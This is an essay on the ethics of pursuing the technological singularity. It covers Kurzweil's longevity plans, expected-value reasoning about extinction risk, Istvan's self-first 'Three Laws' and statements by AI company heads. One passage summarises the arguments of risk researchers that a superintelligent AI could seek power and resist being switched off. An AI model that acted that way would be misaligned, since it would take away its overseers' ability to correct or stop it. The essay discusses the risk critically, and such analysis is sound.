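# Ethical objections to pursuing the technological singularity

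## What the singularity is, and what an objection to pursuing it must show

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Most accounts of it depend on superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Some people expect the singularity and dread it, while others want it and work to bring it about. Critics of the second group think pursuing the singularity is morally wrong, whatever the odds of success.

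The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in the mid-1960s. A machine that far surpassed even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could improve on itself in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If he was right, those who object to building one must justify holding back.

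The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to this runaway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's argument but complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed humanity's physical extinction among the possible results, but thought it might not be the most frightening one, given the various ways people treat animals.

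The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word a more optimistic meaning. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently transforms human life. People would merge with their machines and take control of their own mortality, which he hopes for himself as well as for the species. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes brains growing extra layers of virtual neurons "in the cloud". He stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor borrowed from mathematics and physics, and that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He expects the singularity in about 2045, and in a Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he was sticking to that date.

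In Vinge's account, the singularity ends the human era, while in Kurzweil's it produces a world that he calls "still human". A critic of Vinge's singularity can point to what people would lose, but a critic of Kurzweil's has to explain what is wrong with people getting what they asked for.

### Who pursues it now

AI companies usually call the goal superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects statements of this goal and notes a marked rise in the number of projects that openly aim at it. The founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc. describe their company as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), and was beginning to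 aim past it at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The paper counts Meta and Alibaba among the established companies with the same aim.

Other statements are about speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This is weaker evidence of a wish for superintelligence than Altman's sentence, but it is relevant to how much caution a company is likely to accept.

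A company might want superintelligence without wanting the singularity, hoping to build one very capable system and stop there. Good's loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems, connects the two. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the share of AI engineering that coding agents now do. Anyone who sets out to build superintelligence therefore takes on some risk of runaway improvement, even if they don't want it.

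### Doubting the singularity and objecting to it

Many people reject the singularity because they think it will not happen. Vinge himself described one way it might fail to. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, then the computers of his day fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up". In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) objects that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which every agent could be ranked, and that neither examines the notion at any length. Other sceptics, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, accept that AI may have brilliant ideas but expect procurement, production and everyday practice to slow their effects. If any of these arguments is right, the advocates may be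 wasting their time, but it does not follow that pursuing the singularity is wrong.

The ethical objection is that people should not pursue the singularity, and someone can hold it while thinking that the project will probably fail. Take a sceptic who gives a 5% chance to anyone building superintelligence in the coming decades, and a 10% chance, if that happens, to its killing everyone. The chance of both is 0.5%, or one in two hundred, and no airline would sell tickets for a flight with that chance of crashing. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 40 million deaths.

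Müller makes the related point that even someone who finds the case against the singularity compelling may be mistaken, and that with stakes this high, the risk deserves discussion even if its probability is very low. Rendall and colleagues likewise call it foolish to ignore the warnings, even if one thinks them probably unfounded. This seems right as a reason for discussion, but giving up a technology is a much greater sacrifice than discussing its risks. If *any* probability above zero were enough, a critic could forbid almost any research by imagining a bad enough outcome. So the chance has to be non-negligible, meaning large enough that people would act on it in other parts of life. For a critic who thinks that even a successful singularity would be a loss, the relevant chance is that of success.

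Objecting to the pursuit would also seem pointless if the singularity were bound to come, as Vinge believed. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. But he added that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom over the starting conditions, so conduct still matters. The claim of inevitability is also open to doubt, since Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, whatever American politicians and companies say.

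### Three forms of objection

Some critics object to the outcome of the singularity. They might argue, for example, that a world in which machines make every important decision would be worse for people, even if nobody died. Critics who argue this way need a forecast of what the singularity would bring, and a view of what makes a life or a world go well that explains why this outcome would be worse than the alternative. An advocate can dispute either part. Kurzweil, for instance, disputes the forecast in his answer to those who fear that humanity would lose something vital. He says they are picturing the machines people have met so far, and that future machines will match and then exceed the best human traits.

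Other critics object to risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. They argue that a few companies have no right to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. These critics need evidence that the danger is real, that it falls on people who have not consented, and that nothing else justifies it, but they do not have to show that the gamble is a bad one on average. Showing that nothing else justifies the risk is harder than it looks, because ordinary life is full of risks that nobody agreed to, such as those drivers impose on pedestrians. The critics have to explain why superintelligence is different, presumably because the possible harm is total and permanent and nobody can avoid it.

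The remaining form of objection concerns the motive or character of the people involved, as in "He would stake everyone's life on his own wish not to die." The *motive objection* is the charge that advocates put their own wishes above the safety of everyone else. The *escapism objection* is the charge that their hope is a flight from death, limits or present problems. Either charge must rest on what advocates have said and done. The best evidence is a statement in which an advocate accepts the danger to others for the sake of something he wants, and guesses about psychology count for much less. Even a proven bad motive does not settle whether the project is wrong, since a surgeon who operates for fame may still be performing the right operation.

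### Expected value, and whose lives count

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a disease will certainly kill 100 people this year in a town of 1,000. An engineer can put a drug into the water supply, with a 95% chance of curing everyone and a 5% chance of poisoning the whole town.

- Without the drug, 100 people die.
- With the drug, the expected number of deaths is (0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 50.

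The drug halves the expected deaths, and it would remain the better bet until the chance of poisoning reached 10%.

Suppose the engineer adds the drug at night without telling anyone. His calculations were correct, the drug works, and nobody dies. Many people would still say that he wronged the town because he risked lives he had no right to risk. Someone who judges acts only by their expected results would say that he did well, or at worst that he set a dangerous precedent. This is the disagreement over risk imposition, and better estimates of the drug's safety would not settle it.

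The comparison also depends on whose lives are counted. Suppose that, if the town survives, another 20,000 people will live in it over the coming centuries. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever is chosen, count. The 20,000 are excluded because, if the town dies out, they never exist and so miss nothing. The comparison stays at 50 expected deaths with the drug against 100 without it. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might never exist count too. If each counts as much as a present life, the expected loss with the drug becomes 0.05 × 21,000 = 1,050, more than ten times the loss without it, and the highest tolerable chance of poisoning falls from 10% to just under 0.5%.

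The impersonal view can also favour taking the risk. If the drug also made the land so fertile that 100,000 people could live there later instead of 20,000, the expected number of future lives with the drug would be 95,000, and the impersonal view would favour using it. Advocates who imagine enormous future populations can therefore use the same arithmetic as critics who fear extinction.

### The genetic fallacy

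Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from, or why someone believes it, is the *genetic fallacy*, and objections about motive can easily commit it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but that doesn't count against the structure. Müller notes that talk of superintelligence has clear religious undertones, with its omniscient beings and its promise of immortality beyond the present body. That may well be so, but the forecasts could still be correct. Defenders of the singularity can commit the same fallacy. Müller also raises the possibility that worry about the singularity is just a story about fictional AI that grows out of human fears, but a worry can come from fear and still be correct.

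Appealing to someone's motives is not a fallacy when the conclusion is about that person. A selfish reason for risking other people's lives is relevant to whether the person taking the risk deserves blame. Motives are also relevant to trust. If someone badly wants a forecast to be true, and the forecast rests on judgement that outsiders cannot check, the outsiders have good reason to look for independent evidence before relying on it.

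### What experts think of the extinction risk

Extinction risk is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. According to Rendall and colleagues, researchers who take this risk seriously argue that training rewards what an AI system does without determining why it does it, that more power helps with almost any goal, and that people could not switch off a far cleverer system that had reason to stop them. Those who do not take it seriously tend to expect that AI will remain a tool with no goals of its own, or that it will automate a great deal of work without overturning civilisation. Amadori and colleagues call the second view the "replacement doctrine".

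*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from effectively zero, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some heads of AI companies have given figures in between. Field also surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he wrote to. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a risk can be overstated and still warrant concern. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Field thinks better explanation would help, though it may equally be that people who already worry are the ones who read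 up on the subject.

Field cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. He warns that results even a few years old may no longer hold, and "catastrophic" includes outcomes short of human extinction, so the figure is at best a loose guide to extinction risk. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

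## Ray Kurzweil's plan to outlive death, and the charge of escapism

Ray Kurzweil, who is now 78, hopes never to die of old age. The questions and answers that accompany his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lay out his plan as three "bridges". The first is a personal health programme, which people can start at once, to keep them alive until biotechnology matures. The second is biotechnology, which would overcome most major diseases and slow ageing, giving people time to reach the third bridge, nanotechnology and human-level AI, which would let them live indefinitely. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. Robots the size of blood cells would destroy pathogens, correct errors in DNA and scan the brain from inside, so that a person could keep a backup of it.

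*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still gives 2029 as the date for human-level AI. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so an earlier milestone matters more to him personally. He calls it "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. In a heading in the 2024 book, quoted in Sarosiek's *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025), he promises it to "diligent people" by around 2030. This summer he put it at 2032. By then, he says in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, computers will have generated millions of possible treatments and tried them on "simulated humans". He still expects people to die from accidents, violence and infections, according to Ynetnews' *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, so he isn't promising immortality.

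Kurzweil told the Guardian in 2024 that he takes about 80 pills a day to stay alive until then, with cryonics (freezing his body for later revival) as the fallback. PC Gamer quotes the interview in *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. In remarks on *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates about him, he says a recent drug has removed his worry about heart disease, and he describes the artificial pancreas he wears for his diabetes.

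Kurzweil also wants to bring back his father, Fredric, a conductor who fled Austria in 1938 and died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57, when his son was 22. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the chapter on Kurzweil in the science journalist Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, describes the fifty boxes of letters, music and bills that Kurzweil has kept as raw material. A future AI would combine these with DNA from Fredric's grave and memories that tiny robots had read from the brains of people who knew him, and would build a program that behaves as he did. Kurzweil admits that one could deny that this program would be his father, but he claims it would be more like the man he remembers than Fredric himself would be if he were still alive. He has already made a crude version by feeding his father's writings to a language model, and this "Dad Bot" answered "Love" when he asked it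 for the meaning of life.

Critics who call Kurzweil's plan escapist may mean that his belief is wishful and so unreliable, that the hope draws effort away from problems people could solve now, that refusing to accept death is a failure of character, or that only a few people will get to escape. Kurzweil could be thinking wishfully and still harm nobody, so each charge needs its own test.

### Whether the belief is wishful

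Kurzweil told Rolling Stone that he had "made an issue of overcoming death", and Becker reports that Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to the loss of his father. Rejecting his forecasts because of this motive alone would be the genetic fallacy. But wishes do distort forecasts, and if the wish to overcome death has distorted Kurzweil's, the distortion should show up in the dates he predicts.

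In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment they could still live to enjoy it. Maes had collected public predictions of uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70. The dates supposedly matched every time, but according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

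Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of the 95, the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, so they compared the predicted year with the year of expected death. If the law were true, the two years would usually be close together. They were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases (22%), and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law fails.

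They gave no figure for what chance alone would produce. If the 55 dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each forecaster's expected death, about nine would fall in that ten-year window, so twelve is a slight excess at most. AI Impacts later tested the law another way, using a newer version of the same dataset. If forecasters aimed for the end of their own lives, older ones should name much nearer dates, but the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, close to zero. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found a serious mistake in the original paper, but it affects the comparison of experts with non-experts. She also noted that the database lists several people more than once, including Kurzweil, so the 55 predictions may come from fewer than 55 people.

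A bigger limitation is that the test covered human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that wishful dating should be strongest for events that would, such as uploading and the singularity. The only evidence on those is Maes's lost survey and a small search by Kelly, which showed little more than that many people expect AI within their lifetimes. There is also a selection effect, because the people who publish predictions about AI mostly already think it matters enormously. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide, considers this a worse problem than the law itself. So the evidence counts against a general habit of wishful dating among AI forecasters, but it doesn't settle much about Kurzweil.

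His own dates are ambiguous. He has given 2029 for human-level AI for decades, so he has not kept moving the date to suit his age. But in 2024 he gave the same year for longevity escape velocity, and he will turn 81 in 2029. American life tables, which 24tv.ua cites in *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, give a man of 60 a life expectancy of about 82, just under 22 more years. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what Kelly's law predicts.

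Kurzweil's forecasts have been better in computing than in medicine. In 1990 he said that a computer would beat people at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. His forecast of human-level AI looked eccentric in 2005 and looks much less so now. Becker, who scorns this forecast, cites a 2024 warning by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that another "AI winter" might be close, but none has come. Kurzweil has done badly in medicine. Most major diseases were not conquered in the 2010s, and he had claimed in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". He and his colleagues studied eight long-lived countries and Hong Kong and found that life expectancy there rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, as 24tv.ua reports. That is less than three months per year, while escape velocity requires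 twelve, and the gains were mostly slowing. Kurzweil puts the current rate at about four months per year and expects AI to speed it up.

Kurzweil's forecast depends on what AI will do for medicine, and the past record is a poor guide to that in either direction. Becker mainly objects to the general law of accelerating returns, from which Kurzweil derives such expectations. Kurzweil's chart of ever-faster milestones leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. Economists also found that by 2014 it took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep computer chips improving at the same rate.

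This matters because anyone who justifies a danger by the lives the singularity will save needs a defensible estimate of how many that is. If the medical benefits are less likely than Kurzweil thinks, or will come too late for most people now alive, there is less benefit to weigh against the risk. But a project can be permissible even if its keenest supporter is too optimistic about it.

### The comparison with religion

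Critics often call belief in the singularity wishful by comparing it to religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison most fully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected a new one, in which the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the mind escapes the decaying body and lives on in a machine. He was less interested in refuting these promises than in how they help the people who make them, for example by winning them prestige and research money.

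The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is more hostile. In *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), he described a new religion that had grown out of engineering culture, and he worried that people who want to see a mind in the computer will lower their idea of what a mind is. Becker quotes him as saying that these ideas are "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many of the most influential technologists. Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's book a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of last things without a god. She cites as evidence an imaginary dialogue in the book with a sceptic called Cassandra, who raises doubts so that Kurzweil can dismiss them. Kurzweil doesn't entirely resist the comparison with religion, since he describes evolution as a spiritual process that moves towards the qualities people attribute to God.

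Kurzweil's hopes do resemble religious ones, but the resemblance is weak evidence of escapism. Religion and medicine can both offer hope for the end of disease, and medicine has fulfilled part of that hope. Kurzweil also attaches dates to his claims, so people can check them.

Becker's complaint about the language of inevitability deserves more weight, because calling a technology inevitable excuses its builders from responsibility for what it does. Kurzweil's favourite example of an inevitable trend is Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, but Becker points out that it continued because executives decided to pay for it.

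### Whether it draws effort from problems people can solve now

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker argues against settling Mars because its cold, low gravity and lack of air and water mean that fixing Earth will always be the better option. In his essay *Survival of the Richest* (2018), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff recalls five wealthy men who asked him how to survive a social collapse and keep control of their armed guards. Rushkoff groups their bunkers with Mars colonies and Kurzweil's hope of uploading, as ways of getting away from everyone else. He thinks the men might have done better to treat people well now and so make the collapse less likely.

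Kurzweil would answer that ageing is a present problem too, and that the singularity will solve many of the others. He wrote in 2005 that manufacturing devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, and that this technology would help end poverty and clean up the environment. Anyone who had put off work on poverty because of that forecast would have lost two decades.

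Kurzweil himself did not put off such work, however. In the same questions and answers, he describes urging Congress to fund a crash programme that could sequence a new virus, design a treatment and produce it quickly. That proposal, made fifteen years before the Covid-19 pandemic, was far from escapist. The treatments that keep him alive also help people who do not believe in the singularity, since his artificial pancreas works just as well for other diabetics.

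So the charge needs evidence that particular money or talent would otherwise have done more good, as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres try to show for the AI companies. Where that evidence exists, it should directly affect what people do, because those whose problems go unsolved are real victims. But it is usually a reason to spend less on the project rather than to forbid it. Few people would forbid opera or space telescopes, even though the money spent on them could have bought malaria nets.

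### Whether refusing death is a failure of character

Some critics think Kurzweil is wrong to want to outlive death. Freethink's *Will "The Singularity" rescue us from death?* cites Jack London, who said he would not waste his days trying to prolong them, and asks how time could have any meaning without an end. Sarosiek argues that things matter to a living creature because it can lose them. An immortal being might process information forever, she writes, but nothing would be at stake for it.

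The philosopher Bernard Williams made a more careful argument in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is bored, cold and indifferent. In the end she refuses the elixir and dies.

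Williams argued that some of our desires depend on our being alive, such as the desire for a comfortable old age, while others give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. He called the second kind *categorical* desires and thought death was an evil for anyone who has them, because it frustrates them. But he claimed that they would eventually run out. Endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is me and that person's life is suitably connected to the aims I have now. If my character stays the same, I end up bored, like Elina. If it keeps changing, my distant successor may not be bored, but it is unclear why his projects should give me a reason to survive.

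Kurzweil partly accepts the objection about boredom. He agrees that hundreds of years of unchanged human life would lead to "a deep ennui", but says our minds will grow along with our lives, until the nonbiological part predominates. This is the option of constant change, and Williams would ask what a mostly artificial mind in the year 2500 has to do with the hopes of a man who misses his father. A defender can reply that ordinary lives also change enormously. Few people of seventy still have the aims they had at seven, and we don't conclude that the child had no reason to want to grow up. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), also challenged the claim that a constant character must end in boredom. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, but people can return to others, such as music, food, sex and prayer, again and again if they space them out.

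Even if Williams was right, his argument implies that people should be able to stop living when they have had enough, as Elina did, not that they should die at eighty. Longevity escape velocity would still let people choose when to stop.

Hans Jonas came closer to defending death itself. In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), he argued that a living thing, unlike a stone, has to keep itself in existence by feeding, breathing and avoiding harm. The constant possibility of dying is therefore part of being alive, a burden that feeling makes worthwhile. He considered mortality a blessing because the old make room for the young. If people stopped dying, they would sooner or later have to stop having children, and the world would lose those who see it for the first time. Jonas added that a limit to our days may make us use them well, and that a mind with finite memory could not go on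 for ever without losing its past.

Kurzweil answers worries about overpopulation by saying that nanotechnology will supply the needs of a population of any size. That addresses food, but Jonas was concerned with who would hold power. If leaders never retired, society could stagnate even if everyone were well fed. This objection is about the outcome for everyone, so it could count against the project even if every advocate had an admirable character. It would still be a strange reason to withhold treatment from a sick woman of ninety, and fixed terms of office would be a gentler way to make room for the young.

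Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) criticises the tradition of making peace with death. In the fable, a dragon representing ageing demands thousands of people every day. Nobody can resist it, so the kingdom learns to live with it. Officials run trains to deliver the victims, and sages explain that the dragon gives life its meaning. When engineers propose a missile, respectable people object that it would be unnatural. The missile kills the dragon, and the king realises that thousands of people died for each day of delay. Bostrom argues that people who cannot prevent an evil tend to find reasons to approve of it, and may keep those reasons after it has become preventable. Kurzweil similarly says that we have "rationalized" death because we had no alternative.

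The fable works well against the sages but less well as a defence of the singularity, because its missile can do only limited harm. During the tests, a stray missile hits a hospital and kills hundreds, and the work goes on. Many readers will accept that to prevent thousands of deaths a day, but they might not if the missile could have destroyed the kingdom.

Anyone who tells Kurzweil to accept his mortality also has to account for medicine. Doctors try to prevent death, and nobody accuses them of fleeing reality. Jonas thought that civilisation had a duty to fight premature death, and Freethink is "all in favor" of extending our years "a bit". Both need to distinguish a death that comes too early from one that people should accept, but medical advances keep moving that line. A heart attack at 57 was bad luck in 1970, but a man with the same heart today might take a pill and live to 85. Ageing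 causes most of the diseases that doctors fight, so it is also hard to argue that fighting disease is sensible but fighting ageing as such is not.

Someone who spends every day worrying about death may well be wasting his life, and perhaps Kurzweil is. If so, it is mainly his own loss. Apart from Jonas's point about the young, this argument gives other people no grounds to object to the project.

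### Whether the escape is for a few

According to the publisher's description of Becker's *More Everything Forever*, Silicon Valley's obsession with escaping death is really about "oligarchic power". Sarosiek expects life extension and mental enhancement to remain limited to the privileged, making intelligence something to buy.

Kurzweil replies that new technologies are expensive at first and don't work very well, but are cheap by the time they do. AIDS drugs once cost tens of thousands of dollars a year per patient and did little good, and by 2005 effective ones cost about a hundred dollars a year in poor countries. He estimated that the rich get a new technology about ten years before everyone else, and expected that delay to shrink to two or three years.

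His example is less comforting than he makes it sound. The price fell partly because Indian companies made generic copies and campaigners fought over patents, and millions of people died waiting. People can wait ten years for a mobile phone, but many would die during a ten-year wait for a cure for ageing. Kurzweil's promise of escape velocity to the "diligent" also assumes that they have money and good doctors.

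Still, unequal access is not normally a reason to block a treatment. If it were, hospitals should never have introduced kidney dialysis, which they at first had to ration severely. Forbidding a cure until everyone can have it does not help the people who would go without. The reasonable demand is for fair distribution, and people can demand that while supporting the research.

The case changes if developing the cure endangers people who will never receive it. A patient who cannot afford dialysis is no worse off because a richer one gets it, but a poor farmer would die along with everyone else if superintelligence went wrong. The farmer therefore has his own complaint, whatever Kurzweil feels about death and however good his forecasts are. Anyone pursuing such an escape needs a justification that the people endangered and left behind could accept.

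Kurzweil warned in 2005 that an engineered virus could threaten human existence, and he argued that giving up the new technologies would drive them underground and leave responsible scientists without defences. But when his imaginary questioner asks what would protect us from a pathological AI, he answers "a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner compares this to a tower of turtles, each standing on another, and Kurzweil refers him to chapter 8 of the book.

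## Zoltan Istvan, the heads of the AI companies, and the charge of putting oneself first

Ray Kurzweil wants everyone to have the long life he hopes for. The American writer Zoltan Istvan has gone further and said whose life should come first. His self-published novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013) follows Jethro Knights, a philosopher whose campaign for transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, ageing and death included) leads to a global revolution. Istvan also recommended the novel's "Three Laws of Transhumanism" in an article, to which another transhumanist, Redding (2014), in *Relational Transhumanism*, replied. Slightly shortened, the laws are:

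1. Safeguard your own existence above all else.
2. Strive to become omnipotent as fast as possible, so long as this does not conflict with the first law.
3. Safeguard value in the universe, so long as this does not conflict with the first two.

Other people matter only under the third law, as part of the value in the universe. If Knights could save a ship full of passengers at a small risk to his own life, the first law would require him to let them drown. If the rescue were safe but delayed his research by a year, the second law would probably require the same.

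The "wager" of the title is a milder argument. Someone who loves life wants it to last as long as possible, and nobody can know whether anything follows death. Waiting doesn't improve the odds, so it is reasonable to pursue immortality through science while one still can. This may be a good reason to fund research on ageing, but it doesn't settle how much danger a person may put others in along the way. To get from the wager to the first law, Istvan also needs each reader to believe that their own survival outweighs any number of other lives. Anyone who believed this would have good reason to hope that nobody else did. Redding replied that people normally depend on one another.

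### Istvan's defence of extreme acts

Istvan has defended something close to the first law in his own name. In Merion West's *When We’re Overly Optimistic about the Pace of Life Extension Research*, he compares the human body to a machine that people could keep repairing, and argues that ending death depends on how much money and work go into the research. He expects this to take centuries at the present pace, too long for him to benefit, since he was born in 1973. In the Discovery Institute's *Why Transhumanism Is Unrealistic and Immoral*, the bioethics writer Wesley J. Smith quotes Istvan's conclusion that "morality is defined by the amount of time one has to live". Istvan then defends theft, other illegal acts and "even starting wars", if they are reasonable and tangible ways to speed up life extension.

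Smith, who knows and likes Istvan, thinks this passage deserves condemnation and was dismayed that two published replies discussed only whether Istvan was too pessimistic. He accuses transhumanists of ultimately caring only about "me" staying alive. He also calls their movement utopian and argues that utopians from the French Terror to the Gulag did evil because they thought their cause mattered more than ordinary morality. This seems right as criticism of Istvan's passage, but it generalises from one man to the whole movement, and Redding had objected to the Three Laws from inside that movement years before.

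Istvan calls his extreme acts "utilitarian", but a utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a war that killed one million would bring the end of ageing forward by a year, a utilitarian would have to consider it, though he would want far better evidence than anyone has that wars speed up medicine that much. That argument would be just as strong if Istvan were already immortal. Istvan's argument depends on how long the person acting has left to live, so it would no longer justify starting a war once he was safe from death.

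Istvan has since begun warning about superintelligence. He entered the 2026 race for governor of California as a Democrat, and in BeInCrypto's *California Governor Candidate Warns about AI’s Critical Threat to Humanity*, he says humanity's greatest challenge is to avoid a superintelligence it cannot control. He would like the United States, China and Russia to agree on guardrails. In January 2026, in Diario Financiero's *Zoltan Istvan, escritor y fundador del Partido Transhumanista*, he said he would not count creating a superintelligence as transhumanism unless he was part of it. He also said people would probably stop ageing within ten years, a much more optimistic forecast than the one that had led him to defend war.

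Istvan could have reached this position without giving up the first law, and his website's *About / Contact* page still lists the Three Laws among the concepts he created. A superintelligence that nobody controls could kill him and everyone else. Even his argument for giving robots rights, which Smith attacks in the Discovery Institute's *Robots Should Not Have “Rights”*, is that the robots might then show us mercy. So a person can put himself first and still want AI companies to slow down, and a company head who races ahead is not necessarily more selfish than one who holds back.

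### What the company heads have said

The heads of the AI companies do not profess Istvan's laws. The remark critics quote most readily is one Elon Musk made on 9 July 2025, in a livestream presenting Grok 4, the new model from his company xAI. Fortune (2025) reports that he wondered aloud whether an intelligence far beyond our own would be bad or good for humanity, and predicted that it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Scientific American (2025) gives the same words, and *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) gives a slightly shorter version, so there is little doubt that he said it.

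What Musk meant is less clear. "Reconciled" suggests that he was consoling himself about something he expected to happen anyway, and he did not say that he was building Grok in order to see the outcome. But he was helping to bring about what he had reconciled himself to. He had signed a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, as Buntz points out, and he founded xAI the same year. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, adds that Musk had called AI more "dangerous than nukes", yet xAI released Grok 4 without the industry-standard safety report.

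Other heads have spoken about the danger at least as plainly. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, collects several of their statements. In 2023, Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, a figure that covers misuse and war as well as extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed the 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) also notes Amodei's signature. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no precise figure, but that the probability was not zero and probably not negligible.

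Their stated reasons for building it anyway are mostly about other people. Hassabis has long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died of an illness for which a much better treatment arrived a few years later. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and ran it because he loved the work. In a 2015 email to Musk that later came out in court, he had written that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first.

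### The motive objection in steps

The motive objection to these people runs as follows:

1. They want something for themselves from superintelligence, such as a longer life, money, glory or the chance to see it.
2. They know that building it might kill everyone.
3. They would not impose this risk on others if they did not want that thing.
4. It wrongs people to risk their lives for the sake of something one wants for oneself.
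5. So they wrong everyone else.

Critics often leave the fourth premise unstated, although the conclusion does not follow without it.

The first premise is almost certainly true but weak, because most people, including nurses and campaigners against AI, want something for themselves from their work. The evidence about which personal good matters most is also thin. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström judges that glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money does. He bases this partly on the last paragraph of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which humanity gathers the strength to prevail at the last minute, and he thinks Amodei sees himself as a kind of superhero. That may be a shrewd reading, but many people write grand final paragraphs. Häggström warns in the earlier paper that speculating about other people's psychology can be uncharitable.

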